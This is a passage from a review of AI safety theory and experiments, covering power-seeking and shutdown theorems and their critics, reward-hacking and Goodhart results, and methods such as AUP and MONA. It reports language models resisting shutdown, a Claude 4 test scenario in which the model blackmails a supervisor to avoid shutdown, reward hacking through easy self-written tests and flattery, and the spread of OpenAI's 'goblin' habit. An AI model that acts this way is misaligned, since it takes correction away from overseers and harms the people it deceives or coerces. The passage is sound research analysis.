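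Ngo pointed out that the convergence proofs are for tables, and Turner granted that nobody uses tables for serious applications. Ngo also denied that simplicity alone makes a model useful, citing behaviourism, a simple model of the mind that he thought left the people who studied it understanding minds less well. He called an optimal tabular policy a "cheat sheet" because it lists the right action for every state, whereas skill lets an agent do well without such a list. Skill and a cheat sheet look alike in a tiny world, but he considered them different phenomena, so adding realistic detail to a theory of one would not produce a theory of the other. He also argued that we can reason about strong agents without knowing the optimum. He knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, yet he could say with confidence that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take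 over the world.

Turner's best reply is that an agent can be far from optimal and still avoid bad moves. We can predict that the chess champion Garry Kasparov won't let a beginner checkmate him in two moves, even though we can't predict how he will open the game. The theorem shows that being shut off is a bad move for most goals, and if people can see this, an agent cleverer than people can see it too. Turner also suggested replacing the optimal policy in his definitions with whatever policy a given algorithm produces for each reward, an idea he later developed into a second paper.

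Ngo also objected that the goals a network learns in training might look nothing like the reward functions Turner counted. Perhaps training works well for producing agents that follow rules but poorly for producing agents that plan for consequences. In that case, agents trained on almost any reward could perform well without ever wanting to avoid shutdown.

The Kasparov reply deals with the cheat-sheet charge, at least for an agent that plans towards a goal. In the four-outcome world, such an agent only has to notice that the 4 is in the room. But the reply does not address the objection about goals, because we already know that Kasparov wants to win.

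Turner eventually agreed with Ngo. In a note added to the exchange, he wrote that he had been very wrong to disagree about optimal policies, and that not listening had been a serious error that made his work much less useful. He still thought the theorems were informative about an agent that plans using an internal utility function, whatever reward was used in training.

### Reward as a multiplier

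Turner's change of mind was mostly about reward. On a public list of his mistakes, an entry dated July 2022 says that he spent thousands of hours proving theorems before he realised that "reward is not the optimization target". The slogan is easiest to understand from a learning rule. In a simple policy-gradient method, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, the update after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and receiving reward $r$ is

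$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\, r\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s)$$

where $w$ stands for the network's parameters and the gradient is the direction that makes $a$ more likely. Reward appears only as a multiplier. A reward of 4 strengthens the action four times as much as a reward of 1 would. Nothing in the rule tells the network what reward is or makes it want more.

Suppose a learner in the four-outcome world never tries C. The reward at C then never affects an update, so the trained policy will be the same whether that reward is 4 or 4,000. The 2021 theorem treats this agent as having the goal of reaching C, although training has only given it habits formed at Off, A and B.

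A trained network might still come to pursue reward, or something close to it. Whether it does depends on how it generalises from training, which an optimality result can't establish. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) note in a footnote to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that reward shapes how a network generalises but does not ensure that the network will optimise reward in new situations.

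### Retargetable agents

The main purpose of Turner and Tadepalli was to do without optimal policies. They consider any procedure that takes a setting $u$, such as a reward function, and ends in some outcome. Write $f(A \mid u)$ for the probability that it ends in the set of outcomes $A$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some rearrangement $\phi$ reverses every preference for $A$:

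$$f(A \mid u) > f(B \mid u) \;\Rightarrow\; f(A \mid \phi\cdot u) < f(B \mid \phi\cdot u)$$

The proof uses the swapping argument again. Every setting that favours $A$ has a partner that favours $B$, so $A$ can't have a majority in any orbit. If $n$ rearrangements turn settings that favour $A$ into settings that favour $B$, and they never produce the same setting twice, then $B$ is favoured at least $n$ times as often as $A$. In the four-outcome world $n$ is 3, which gives the ratio of 18 to 6.

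Maximising reward is only one way to meet the condition. An agent that seeks the *lowest* reward also avoids Off in 18 cases, because the 1 falls on Off in only six. An agent that ignores rewards, picks one of the four outcomes at random and goes there will stay on three times out of four. The coin-tosser, by contrast, randomises its individual moves. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first kind of randomness to driving to a random destination, and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that always chooses Off is not retargetable.

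The theorem replaces optimality with the assumption that changing the setting changes where the agent ends up, and in the right pattern. Real learners can violate this assumption. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, an early neural-network version of Q-learning, never learns to leave the first room, so rewards placed elsewhere can't influence it. Go-Explore, which was built for exploration, can probably be directed to many parts of the temple. If an algorithm can find both a key in the first room and a sword a few rooms away, swapping the values of keys and swords is enough to make it leave the first room.

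From this they speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable. A general-purpose learner is useful because its designers can apply it to many tasks, and if this argument is right, the same flexibility makes it tend to seek power. The conjecture is interesting, but it comes from an interpretation of one game and not from the theorem.

The answer also depends on what the setting controls. At the start of the game the player has five possible actions. Suppose only climbing down the ladder avoids death. If the setting controls a single action, four of the five choices are fatal, so most settings lead to death. If it controls the final outcome, most settings keep the player alive, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. The same theorem applies in both cases and leads to opposite conclusions. Using it to forecast a trained network's behaviour therefore requires knowing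 whether the training process can steer single actions or final outcomes, and only experiments on the network can settle that.

### Goals that fit the training data

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) studied the gap between the reward used in training and the goal an agent learns. The philosopher David Thorstad, the most persistent critic of these theorems, explains their argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). By his account, they assume that the agent learns *some* reward function that makes it behave optimally in every state it met in training. That function need not be the true one, and it could assign any rewards to states the agent never met. Krakovna and Kramar treat all the reward functions that fit the training data as equally likely.

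Now the agent reaches a new situation in which one action shuts it down and the others lead to other unfamiliar states. For any learned reward function that favours shutdown, we can swap the reward of the off state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to. Shutdown is then no longer optimal if the agent is patient enough. The swap affects only unvisited states, so the new function fits the training data exactly as well as the old one and is just as likely. In the simplest case, with nine such states to return to, the agent will favour shutdown only one time in ten.

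This theorem answers part of Ngo's objection because it no longer assumes that the agent pursues its training reward, but it still assumes that the agent optimises some reward function. Thorstad disputes the claim that all the candidates are equally likely. He imagines someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and then comes across an unattended albino snake. If training put no constraint on unvisited states, this person would be as likely to steal the albino snake as to leave it alone. Real networks learn features that many situations share, such as whether an act is theft, and apply them to new cases.

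Treating all the candidates as equally likely in effect turns the agent back into a tabular learner, with rewards in place of action values. Thorstad does accept a more modest worry, that training may include too few shutdown requests, and he agrees that adding more would improve safety.

### Thorstad on counting

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) applies the 2021 theorem to a case in which designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If nine such states replace Off in the four-outcome world, there are twelve outcomes, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland in three-quarters of the possible assignments. The argument that the agent would tend to avoid shutdown now implies that it will tend to choose Dreamland, where it is harmless.

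Defenders of the theorem can accept this conclusion, in which case the danger is easy to fix, or they can reply that a sensible agent would see that counting sheep in nine ways is no better than counting them in one. Thorstad sympathises with the second reply, but making it means giving up the idea that the number of states indicates what an agent is likely to want. The objection is strong because it assumes nothing about how capable or moral the agent is. It shows that the count of states depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world.

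His other main objection is to the swaps. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of a robber, but that doesn't show the man could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more dangerous. Thorstad concludes that we need to know how an agent acquired its values before a count of rearranged values can be evidence about its behaviour.

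This leaves open how well real training instils good values. Thorstad himself assumes that a very capable system would learn enough morality from imperfect data. Part of his evidence is a conversation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do.

He also argues that the theorem supports the wrong premise. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. POWER is only the ability to achieve goals, which would also be useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales. Turner and colleagues presented the step from seeking POWER to gathering resources at others' expense as a conjecture, so the objection applies more to people who cite the theorem as proof of the danger than to the theorem itself.

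*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the critique, adds what Thorstad calls the wise fool problem: the models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but represent their minds with simple reinforcement learning. This objection is less convincing against an optimality result, which places no limit on how an agent works out its policy.

Thorstad draws the methodological lesson that theorists cannot derive power-seeking from almost no assumptions about an agent or its designers, as they had hoped to do. He thinks future work will have to say which kind of power it means, and to include assumptions about the agent's architecture, ability to learn and training environment.

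### Turner's verdict, and the value of persuasion

In October 2024, Turner wrote that he was proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis and thought the formal definitions captured something real. But he wrote that the papers treat reward as the agent's goal, and that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper so that it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are practically useful for predicting what reinforcement learning will produce. He had moved to experiments on neural networks long before then.

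He was less critical of the 2022 paper. He thought it made a milder version of the mistake about reward and might apply to realistic agents, and he recommended it as the better of the two for explaining concerns about power-seeking to machine-learning researchers. But he had been reluctant to publicise it because he feared it would encourage a misguided picture of AI systems as utility maximisers.

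This points to a benefit of theory separate from the four roles of fixing concepts, refuting claims, supplying methods and predicting behaviour. A proof can persuade people who distrust informal argument. The 2021 paper answered the sceptics who spoke of human instincts by showing that many optimal agents, which have no instincts, avoid shutdown. That refutes the claim that only a machine with a built-in drive to survive could resist being switched off. NeurIPS chose the paper for a spotlight talk, which brought the argument to an audience outside AI safety. The risk is that this audience will also accept the forecast about trained systems, which the proof does not support and which its author no longer believes it can support.

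### Shutdown resistance in language models

Since then, researchers have measured whether language models resist shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model was told that its next request for a problem would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad's paper on shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

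Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction made clear that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2%. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, then explained to three models how to let themselves be shut down, which was to keep requesting problems, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models the reason for the shutdown, which was that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

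The original result seems to support the theorems, because the models avoided a shutdown that would have prevented them from finishing their task, but it has simpler explanations. The models had instructions to finish the problems and a warning about a script, and they may have treated the script as an obstacle. Training that rewards finished tasks could also have left them with a habit of working around obstacles without reasoning about their own survival.

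The follow-up experiment favours confusion about the instructions over self-preservation, at least in this one task. An agent that wanted to preserve itself should resist at least as much on hearing that it is about to be wiped, but these models stopped resisting. Thorstad also describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown. Unclear instructions don't explain blackmail well, though a model trained on a great deal of fiction might have been continuing a familiar plot.

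None of these experiments tests the theorems directly. A theorem about *most* reward functions is consistent with both a model that resists 95% of the time and one that never resists, since either model's goal could belong to the majority or the minority. A direct test would vary the goal. Researchers could put a model in the four-outcome world, give it each of the 24 possible rankings of the outcomes, and count how often it avoids Off. A model that followed every ranking would avoid Off 18 times, as the theorem predicts, and switch itself off in the other six cases, which are the ones that matter most for safety.

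## Why counterexamples in small worlds can carry over when guarantees do not

The theorem about interruptible Q-learners is a guarantee, and its proof no longer holds once a neural network replaces the table. A counterexample refutes a general claim even if it comes from a very small world. For example, a world with a single state and a few actions can refute the claim that maximising a reward learned from data is always safe if the learned reward's average error is small. Nothing we later learn about bigger worlds will make that claim true. By contrast, a proof that the claim holds in every world of up to a hundred states would not show that it held in a world with a hundred and one.

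A counterexample in a small world refutes a claim about all MDPs, but using it against a claim about language models requires showing that the same conditions can arise in a language model's setting. This is often easy. A language model that answers one prompt and stops is choosing among a huge number of actions in a single state, so a failure that needs only one state and a few actions can occur there too. People who want to keep the claim can add an assumption that rules out the failure, such as that reward models don't make the kind of error that causes it. This is progress, because researchers can then check the assumption.

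A counterexample doesn't show how common a failure is, which matters for three results that Joar Skalse proved with colleagues.

### Unhackable rewards

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train an agent on a proxy, a reward that approximates the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving the proxy could make the true outcome worse. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

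$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the return under one can never lower it under the other. This is trivially true if the two reward functions rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues asked whether there are any other cases.

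Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1, but the designer rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable. A plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms and loses at most 1 by neglecting the kitchen, so it can't be worse overall. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms.

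The proxy that looked safe is hackable if the robot can act at random. One policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, which earns an expected 0.5 under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen, which earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy. The first policy therefore scores higher than the second on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every finite MDP. Recall that a policy's expected return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. If we plot each policy as a point by its visit counts, the policies that earn the same return under a given reward therefore lie on a flat surface. Pick a policy and draw the surface through it for each of the two rewards. If the surfaces cross, they divide the space around the point into four wedges, and in one of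 these the first return is higher and the second is lower. As long as the set of policies includes every small adjustment of the action probabilities around that point, some policy lies in the wedge, and the rewards are hackable. Unhackable rewards must therefore share the same surfaces, which means that they rank all policies identically. (They could also rank them in exactly opposite orders, but then they would be hackable.)

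This result covers the set of all stationary policies, which are those that don't change over time. It also covers much smaller sets, such as policies whose proxy return is within some margin of the best possible, or those that nearly always take the same action in each state. So a designer can't avoid the problem by assuming that training will only find policies that score well.

A finite set of policies has gaps, so the wedge may be empty. To find an unhackable proxy for such a set, Skalse and colleagues gradually change the true reward into its negative, which would reverse every comparison between policies. Each comparison must pass through a tie before it reverses, so they stop at the first tie. The resulting reward treats some policies as equal when they aren't, but it puts none in the wrong order. This works for the deterministic policies of a finite MDP because they form a finite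 set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition, omitted from the original theorem, that the visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. On a line, a reward can only rise in one direction, rise in the other, or stay constant, so it can't tie some policies while distinguishing others.

The theorem about all stationary policies doesn't strictly apply to language models, even though they choose their words at random. Its proof requires being able to make every small adjustment to the policy's probabilities, and a network with a few billion parameters can't independently adjust the probabilities of some 10⁵¹ possible ten-token answers. But most of the reasoning transfers, because one step from the more general proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* still works. If changing a policy in some direction raises one return and lowers the other, a small step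 in that direction produces a policy that one reward ranks above the original and the other ranks below it. This is also true when the step changes a network's parameters. Such a direction exists unless both returns rise fastest in exactly the same direction, which would be very unlikely for an imperfect proxy.

This result is less alarming than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the cleaning example, a robot that fully optimises the proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom, for a true return of at least 2, which is more than either of the policies that made the rewards hackable earns. They also call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a proxy as hackable if some behaviour would score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, even if training would never find that behaviour. A robot learning to wash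 dishes won't solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the proxy wouldn't reward it for doing so.

One remedy is to ignore small disagreements. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does this for agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world, where reversed rankings are also nearly unavoidable. The resulting guarantee requires a much more accurate model as the task gets longer. Suppose the designer will tolerate reversals of up to a tenth of the largest possible return. With a discount factor of 0.9, which corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead, the guarantee holds if the model misplaces at most 1.2% of the probability of the next state. With a discount factor of 0.99, or about a hundred steps, the limit falls to 0.11%.

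### Goodhart's law as geometry

Hackability is a property of pairs of policies, regardless of which one an agent reaches first. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) also studied the path that training takes between policies. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In machine learning it usually refers to a curve in which the true return first rises and then falls as training improves the proxy. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had already measured this curve in language models, and Karwowski and colleagues wanted to explain it.

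Their explanation begins with the same plot of visit counts. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward is an arrow in the direction that increases return fastest. Training on the proxy roughly follows the proxy's arrow until it hits a face, then has to turn and move along that face.

In one case small enough to work out by hand, an assistant handles two kinds of request. On the first kind it checks its facts with probability $x$, and on the second it praises the user with probability $y$, so the possible policies form a square. The proxy reward is 2 for checking facts and 1 for praise. The true reward is the same for checking facts but −1 for praise. Training starts in the middle of the square, and because the proxy rewards checking twice as much as praise, $x$ rises twice as fast as $y$.

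| Stage of training | $x$ | $y$ | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Assistant always checks facts | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

At first, the assistant gains more true return from checking its facts than it loses from praise. Once it always checks, it can raise the proxy only by praising more, so the true return falls. With more states and actions, training hits many faces of the solid, and each time it turns, the true return may start to fall. This risk is smaller if the angle between the arrows for the proxy and true reward is small. If that angle is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, the true return must rise at first.

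This suggests a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. As training continues, its direction turns further from the proxy's arrow, and the proxy gains less for each unit of distance. Some true reward within the angle $\theta$ could start to fall once this gain drops below

$$\sin\theta \times \lVert R_1 \rVert,$$

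where $\lVert R_1 \rVert$ is the length of the proxy's arrow (measured within the space of possible visit counts). In the example, $\sin\theta$ is 0.8 and the arrow has a length of about 2.24, so the threshold is 1.79. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance and the second gains only 1, so the rule stops training when the assistant always checks its facts, which is the best point on the path. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, when the gain keeps shrinking in this way, their rule gives the best worst-case result of any stopping point along the path.

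The rule can sacrifice reward because it is designed for the worst case. A true reward of 0.4 for checking facts and 2.2 for praise would make the same angle with the proxy, on the other side. Under that reward, stopping gives 2.05, whereas continuing would give 2.6. The designer knows only the angle, so the rule must treat both cases alike.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in grids, cliff worlds, trees and random MDPs of up to 512 states. They drew the true rewards at random and built proxies at varying distances from them. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of world. The 19.3% measures how often the fall happens, which a counterexample alone can't do, but only for random rewards in toy environments, and people don't write proxies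 at random. The stopping rule also needs a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and nobody can write the true reward down. If the bound is too low, the result can be as bad as training without the rule.

The curve does appear in language models. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning drove a proxy reward to about 0.9 within 50 steps, while the true reward improved early and then collapsed. The geometric account fits this result well. But it would also have fitted a steady rise, and researchers knew about the curve before they had the theory, so I would say the account explains the curve but did not predict it.

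A second observation, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), fits the geometric account less well. The paper examines a simpler kind of optimisation, in which a model writes several answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. As the number of answers grew, the true reward often rose and then fell, but in some cases it fell from the start. In the geometric account, the true reward can fall from the start if the angle between the rewards is more than 90 degrees. It can also appear to do so if the starting point is close to a face, because the guaranteed rise may then be too short to notice. A pretrained model starts close to many faces, since it gives most possible answers almost no probability.

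### Small average error, large loss

Engineers often learn the proxy from data by training a reward model to predict people's judgements, then check its average error on similar data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low average error doesn't ensure low regret, which is how far a policy's true return falls below that of the best policy.

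Suppose a reward model is exact except on one response, which appears in the data with probability 0.001. Its true reward is 0, but the model predicts 1. The best other response has a true reward of 0.9. The average error is 0.001 × 1 = 0.001, which would pass almost any test. But a policy that maximises the predicted reward gives the bad response every time and earns 0 when it could have earned 0.9. The test weights each error by how often the response appears in the data, while the optimiser selects the response with the highest prediction, however rare it is.

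Fluri and colleagues also prove that if the data cover every response, a small enough average error ensures low regret. In a world with one state, suppose each response appears with probability at least $p$ and the average error is $\varepsilon$. The errors on any two responses then add up to at most $\varepsilon/p$, so the loss from choosing the wrong one is at most $\varepsilon/p$. In the example this bound is 1, which allows the loss of 0.9. An average error below 0.0009 would have prevented this failure, because the bad response could no longer outscore the good one.

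If the same bound is applied to a language model with 10⁵¹ possible ten-token answers, at least one answer must have a probability of 10⁻⁵¹ or less. The bound is therefore useless unless the average error is below 10⁻⁵¹, which no engineer could measure or achieve. The counterexample, however, becomes easier to build, because there are more rare answers for the reward model to get wrong.

The penalty for straying from the reference policy is a partial defence. It is usually a number $\lambda$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best policy under this penalty has a simple form:

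$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\lambda}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the reference policy's probability of response $y$ and $\hat r(y)$ is the predicted reward. Suppose the reference policy gives the bad response with probability 0.001 and the response worth 0.9 otherwise.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Probability of the bad response | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 0.90 |
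| 0.02 | 13% | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 96% | 0.04 |

Halving the penalty from 0.02 to 0.01 turns a modest loss into a nearly total one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the general pattern that the effect of proxy errors grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

A strong penalty works in this example, but Fluri and colleagues show that regularisation doesn't remove the problem in general. By the formula, if we make the bad response ten times rarer, its predicted reward has to rise by only about $2.3\lambda$ for the trained policy to choose it as often as before. Its contribution to the average error still shrinks, because the rarity outweighs the larger error. So for any fixed penalty and any positive limit on the average error, a bad response can be rare enough to stay within the limit and overrated enough to cause a large loss.

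This construction needs a reward model that gives some very rare responses very high scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies when that happens. If the errors are light-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare quickly enough, loosening the penalty can make the true return arbitrarily high. If they are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors are more common than that, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the reference policy. The theory shows that this property matters, but Kwa and colleagues had to measure real reward models to find out which kind of errors they have. The ones they measured looked light-tailed, which is good news for current practice, though they warn that future sources of reward may not be.

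### Skalse's defence

None of these three results depends on Q-learning. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse points out that "reinforcement learning" can mean a family of algorithms or a problem setting, and his theorems are about the problem setting. He therefore thinks critics who dismiss them as theory about outdated algorithms have misunderstood what they are about. He compares the theorems to game theory, which can help us understand a conflict even if nobody involved is calculating an equilibrium. He also expects reward optimisation to remain necessary for going beyond what people already know how to do, and hopes such theory will eventually provide quantitative safety guarantees.

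This is a good answer to the objection about tables. The example with the bad response works the same way whether the optimiser is a neural network, a search program or a person who sorts the responses by predicted reward and picks the top one. The answer is a little weaker for the Goodhart paper, because its account of the curve depends on the assumption that training roughly follows the steepest path.

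A different objection is that the theorems describe the worst case. A theorem that doesn't mention the algorithm has to allow for every policy and every error, including ones no training run would find. A response with a probability of 10⁻⁵¹ makes the guarantee useless, but a model will practically never produce that response in training, so it can't be rewarded for it directly. (Rewards for similar responses might still make it gradually more likely.) *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) develops this objection mathematically for policy-gradient training. It finds that the effects of errors in a proxy can differ widely, depending on the proxy, the initial policy and the learning algorithm. Measures of reward-model quality typically correlated better with a language model's performance after training when they took into account how harmful the errors were.

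*Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes a similar correction to the definition of reward hacking. It requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as typical human driving. An optimised policy is hacking the reward if it earns less true reward than the base policy did. The existence of two misranked policies somewhere in the set is no longer enough to count as reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues had themselves asked for work of this kind, weighting each misranking by the chance that training encounters it. The theorems therefore remain true despite the worst-case objection, but they are a starting point for a theory that must include the learner.

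Skalse also concedes that his agenda doesn't help with inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained network acquires the goal that its reward expresses, and that this may be a bigger problem than specifying the reward. Turner came to see the same gap in his power-seeking theorems. The gap matters less here, because a designer has reason to fix a bad reward whatever goal the network acquires, but these theorems still evaluate the reward and not the system trained on it.

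### Goblins in ChatGPT

A case from OpenAI's training shows how much the theorems do not cover. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their answers. Mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after that model's launch. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal meant to identify good answers accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as everywhere else.

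The theorem about unhackable rewards applies to this case, but only because it applies to nearly every proxy. It implies that OpenAI's reward signal and its users' actual preferences would rank some policies in opposite orders, which is also true of rewards that cause no trouble. The result about average error is closer to the mechanism, since a preference for creature metaphors is easy to miss while such metaphors are rare, and training then makes them common. The Goodhart curve is harder to check because the published figures cover mentions of goblins but not the quality of the answers.

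No one could have predicted from the theorems how small the damage would be. A worst-case theorem allows for the loss of nearly all the true reward, but these models still answered questions competently, with some odd vocabulary. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), hacking in large models rarely looks like a total collapse. More often, the model learns to look good under evaluation without doing what its developers wanted.

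The theorems also did not indicate that the habit would spread. The Decoder reports that a feedback loop in training carried it from the Nerdy personality into other modes. In a tabular learner, rewarding goblins in one set of states would not change the entries for any other states. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company retired the personality in March, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

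## Training methods that moved from gridworlds to neural networks

A counterexample shows engineers that training can go wrong, but a training method might give them a remedy. Researchers have taken at least four safety methods from toy worlds to larger systems. One limits side effects, one discourages resistance to shutdown, and two address reward hacking.

### Preserving attainable utility

Before proving his power-seeking theorems, Alexander Turner worked on preventing side effects. Someone who asks a robot to clean a room won't think to tell it not to break the vases, and nobody could list every kind of damage in advance. An impact measure would make such a list unnecessary by penalizing drastic actions in general.

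Earlier impact measures looked at how much an action changed the state of the world. Turner thought that impact was a matter of what people and agents can still achieve afterwards. A bomb in a city ruins lives, but nobody would care if it went off in an empty desert. In 2018 he proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing its own ability to achieve a range of goals. Leaving out a scaling factor, the agent's reward becomes

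$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,Q^*_{R_i}(s,a) - Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

$R$ is the reward for the task, $\varnothing$ is the action of doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. $R_1$ to $R_n$ are randomly generated auxiliary rewards. $Q^*_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$. The agent tracks how well it could do on the auxiliary rewards but never pursues them.

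Suppose a crate stands on the shortest route to the goal, and pushing it would wedge it permanently in a corner. One auxiliary reward is given for having the crate in the middle of the room. The agent could still earn 10 under this reward after doing nothing, but 0 after pushing the crate, so the push adds 10 to the sum. Walking around the crate adds almost nothing.

Because of the absolute value, gaining an ability costs as much as losing one. If an operator is about to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves it with 0 under every auxiliary reward, while disabling the switch might leave it with 8. The penalty counts those 8 in full. (Turner's later definition of POWER averages attainable values of this kind.)

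Turner and his co-authors tested the penalty in five gridworlds, each with one side effect to avoid: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person who paces back and forth, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person. An agent that planned with a perfect model of the grid avoided all five.

The vase tests for a flaw in cruder penalties that compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. Under such a penalty, an agent might rescue the vase, collect its reward, and then put the vase back so that it breaks after all. AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so putting the rescued vase back counts as a new impact.

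"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" (2020) moved attainable utility preservation, which penalizes an agent for changing how much it could earn under an auxiliary reward, from gridworlds to SafeLife. SafeLife's randomly generated levels are based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live, spread or die according to fixed rules. The agent earns reward for destroying red cells and finishing the level. Fragile green patterns lie in the way, but the task reward doesn't depend on them. The levels have far too many states for a table, so both the policy and the estimate of what the agent could earn under the auxiliary reward had to come from neural networks. With only one random auxiliary reward, the trained agent completed its task while avoiding much of the damage to the green patterns.

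No theorem had predicted that one random goal would be enough. Turner wrote that he would have thought the idea nuts two years earlier, and he took his surprise as a sign that something was wrong with researchers' models of reinforcement learning environments.

Turner nevertheless had little hope of restraining advanced AI systems with impact measures. Developers under competitive pressure might drop a penalty that made training more expensive. If nobody knew how to give powerful systems good goals, a single developer who set the penalty too low could cause a disaster. And limiting each system's impact might not help if the harm came gradually from many systems. He valued the research mainly because it made people less confused about impact and power. Another researcher who had worked on impact measures later agreed that they were otherwise not very useful for alignment, and had also moved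 on to other work.

In October 2024 Turner wrote that the uses he had suggested for AUP now seemed "quaint". He had expected advanced AI to come from robotics and from agents competing in simulated games, but it came from models that learn language and human concepts. He found it hard to imagine that a robot built on such a model, knowing you wanted a clean room, would take the request so literally that it smashed the vases to finish sooner. He thought it might still break one by accident, through lack of skill. He also thought AUP might one day help language-model agents check with people before drastic actions, though he added that perhaps you could just ask them to check.

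The method scaled, but the problem researchers expected changed as it did. Turner's argument only covers a machine that misunderstands what people want, not one that understands but does something else because training rewarded that.

### MONA and hacks that take several steps

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies cases in which language models hack their rewards in at least two steps, each useless without the others. For example, a model that writes tests for a program and then writes the program can write only easy tests and pass them with a bad program.

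MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to.

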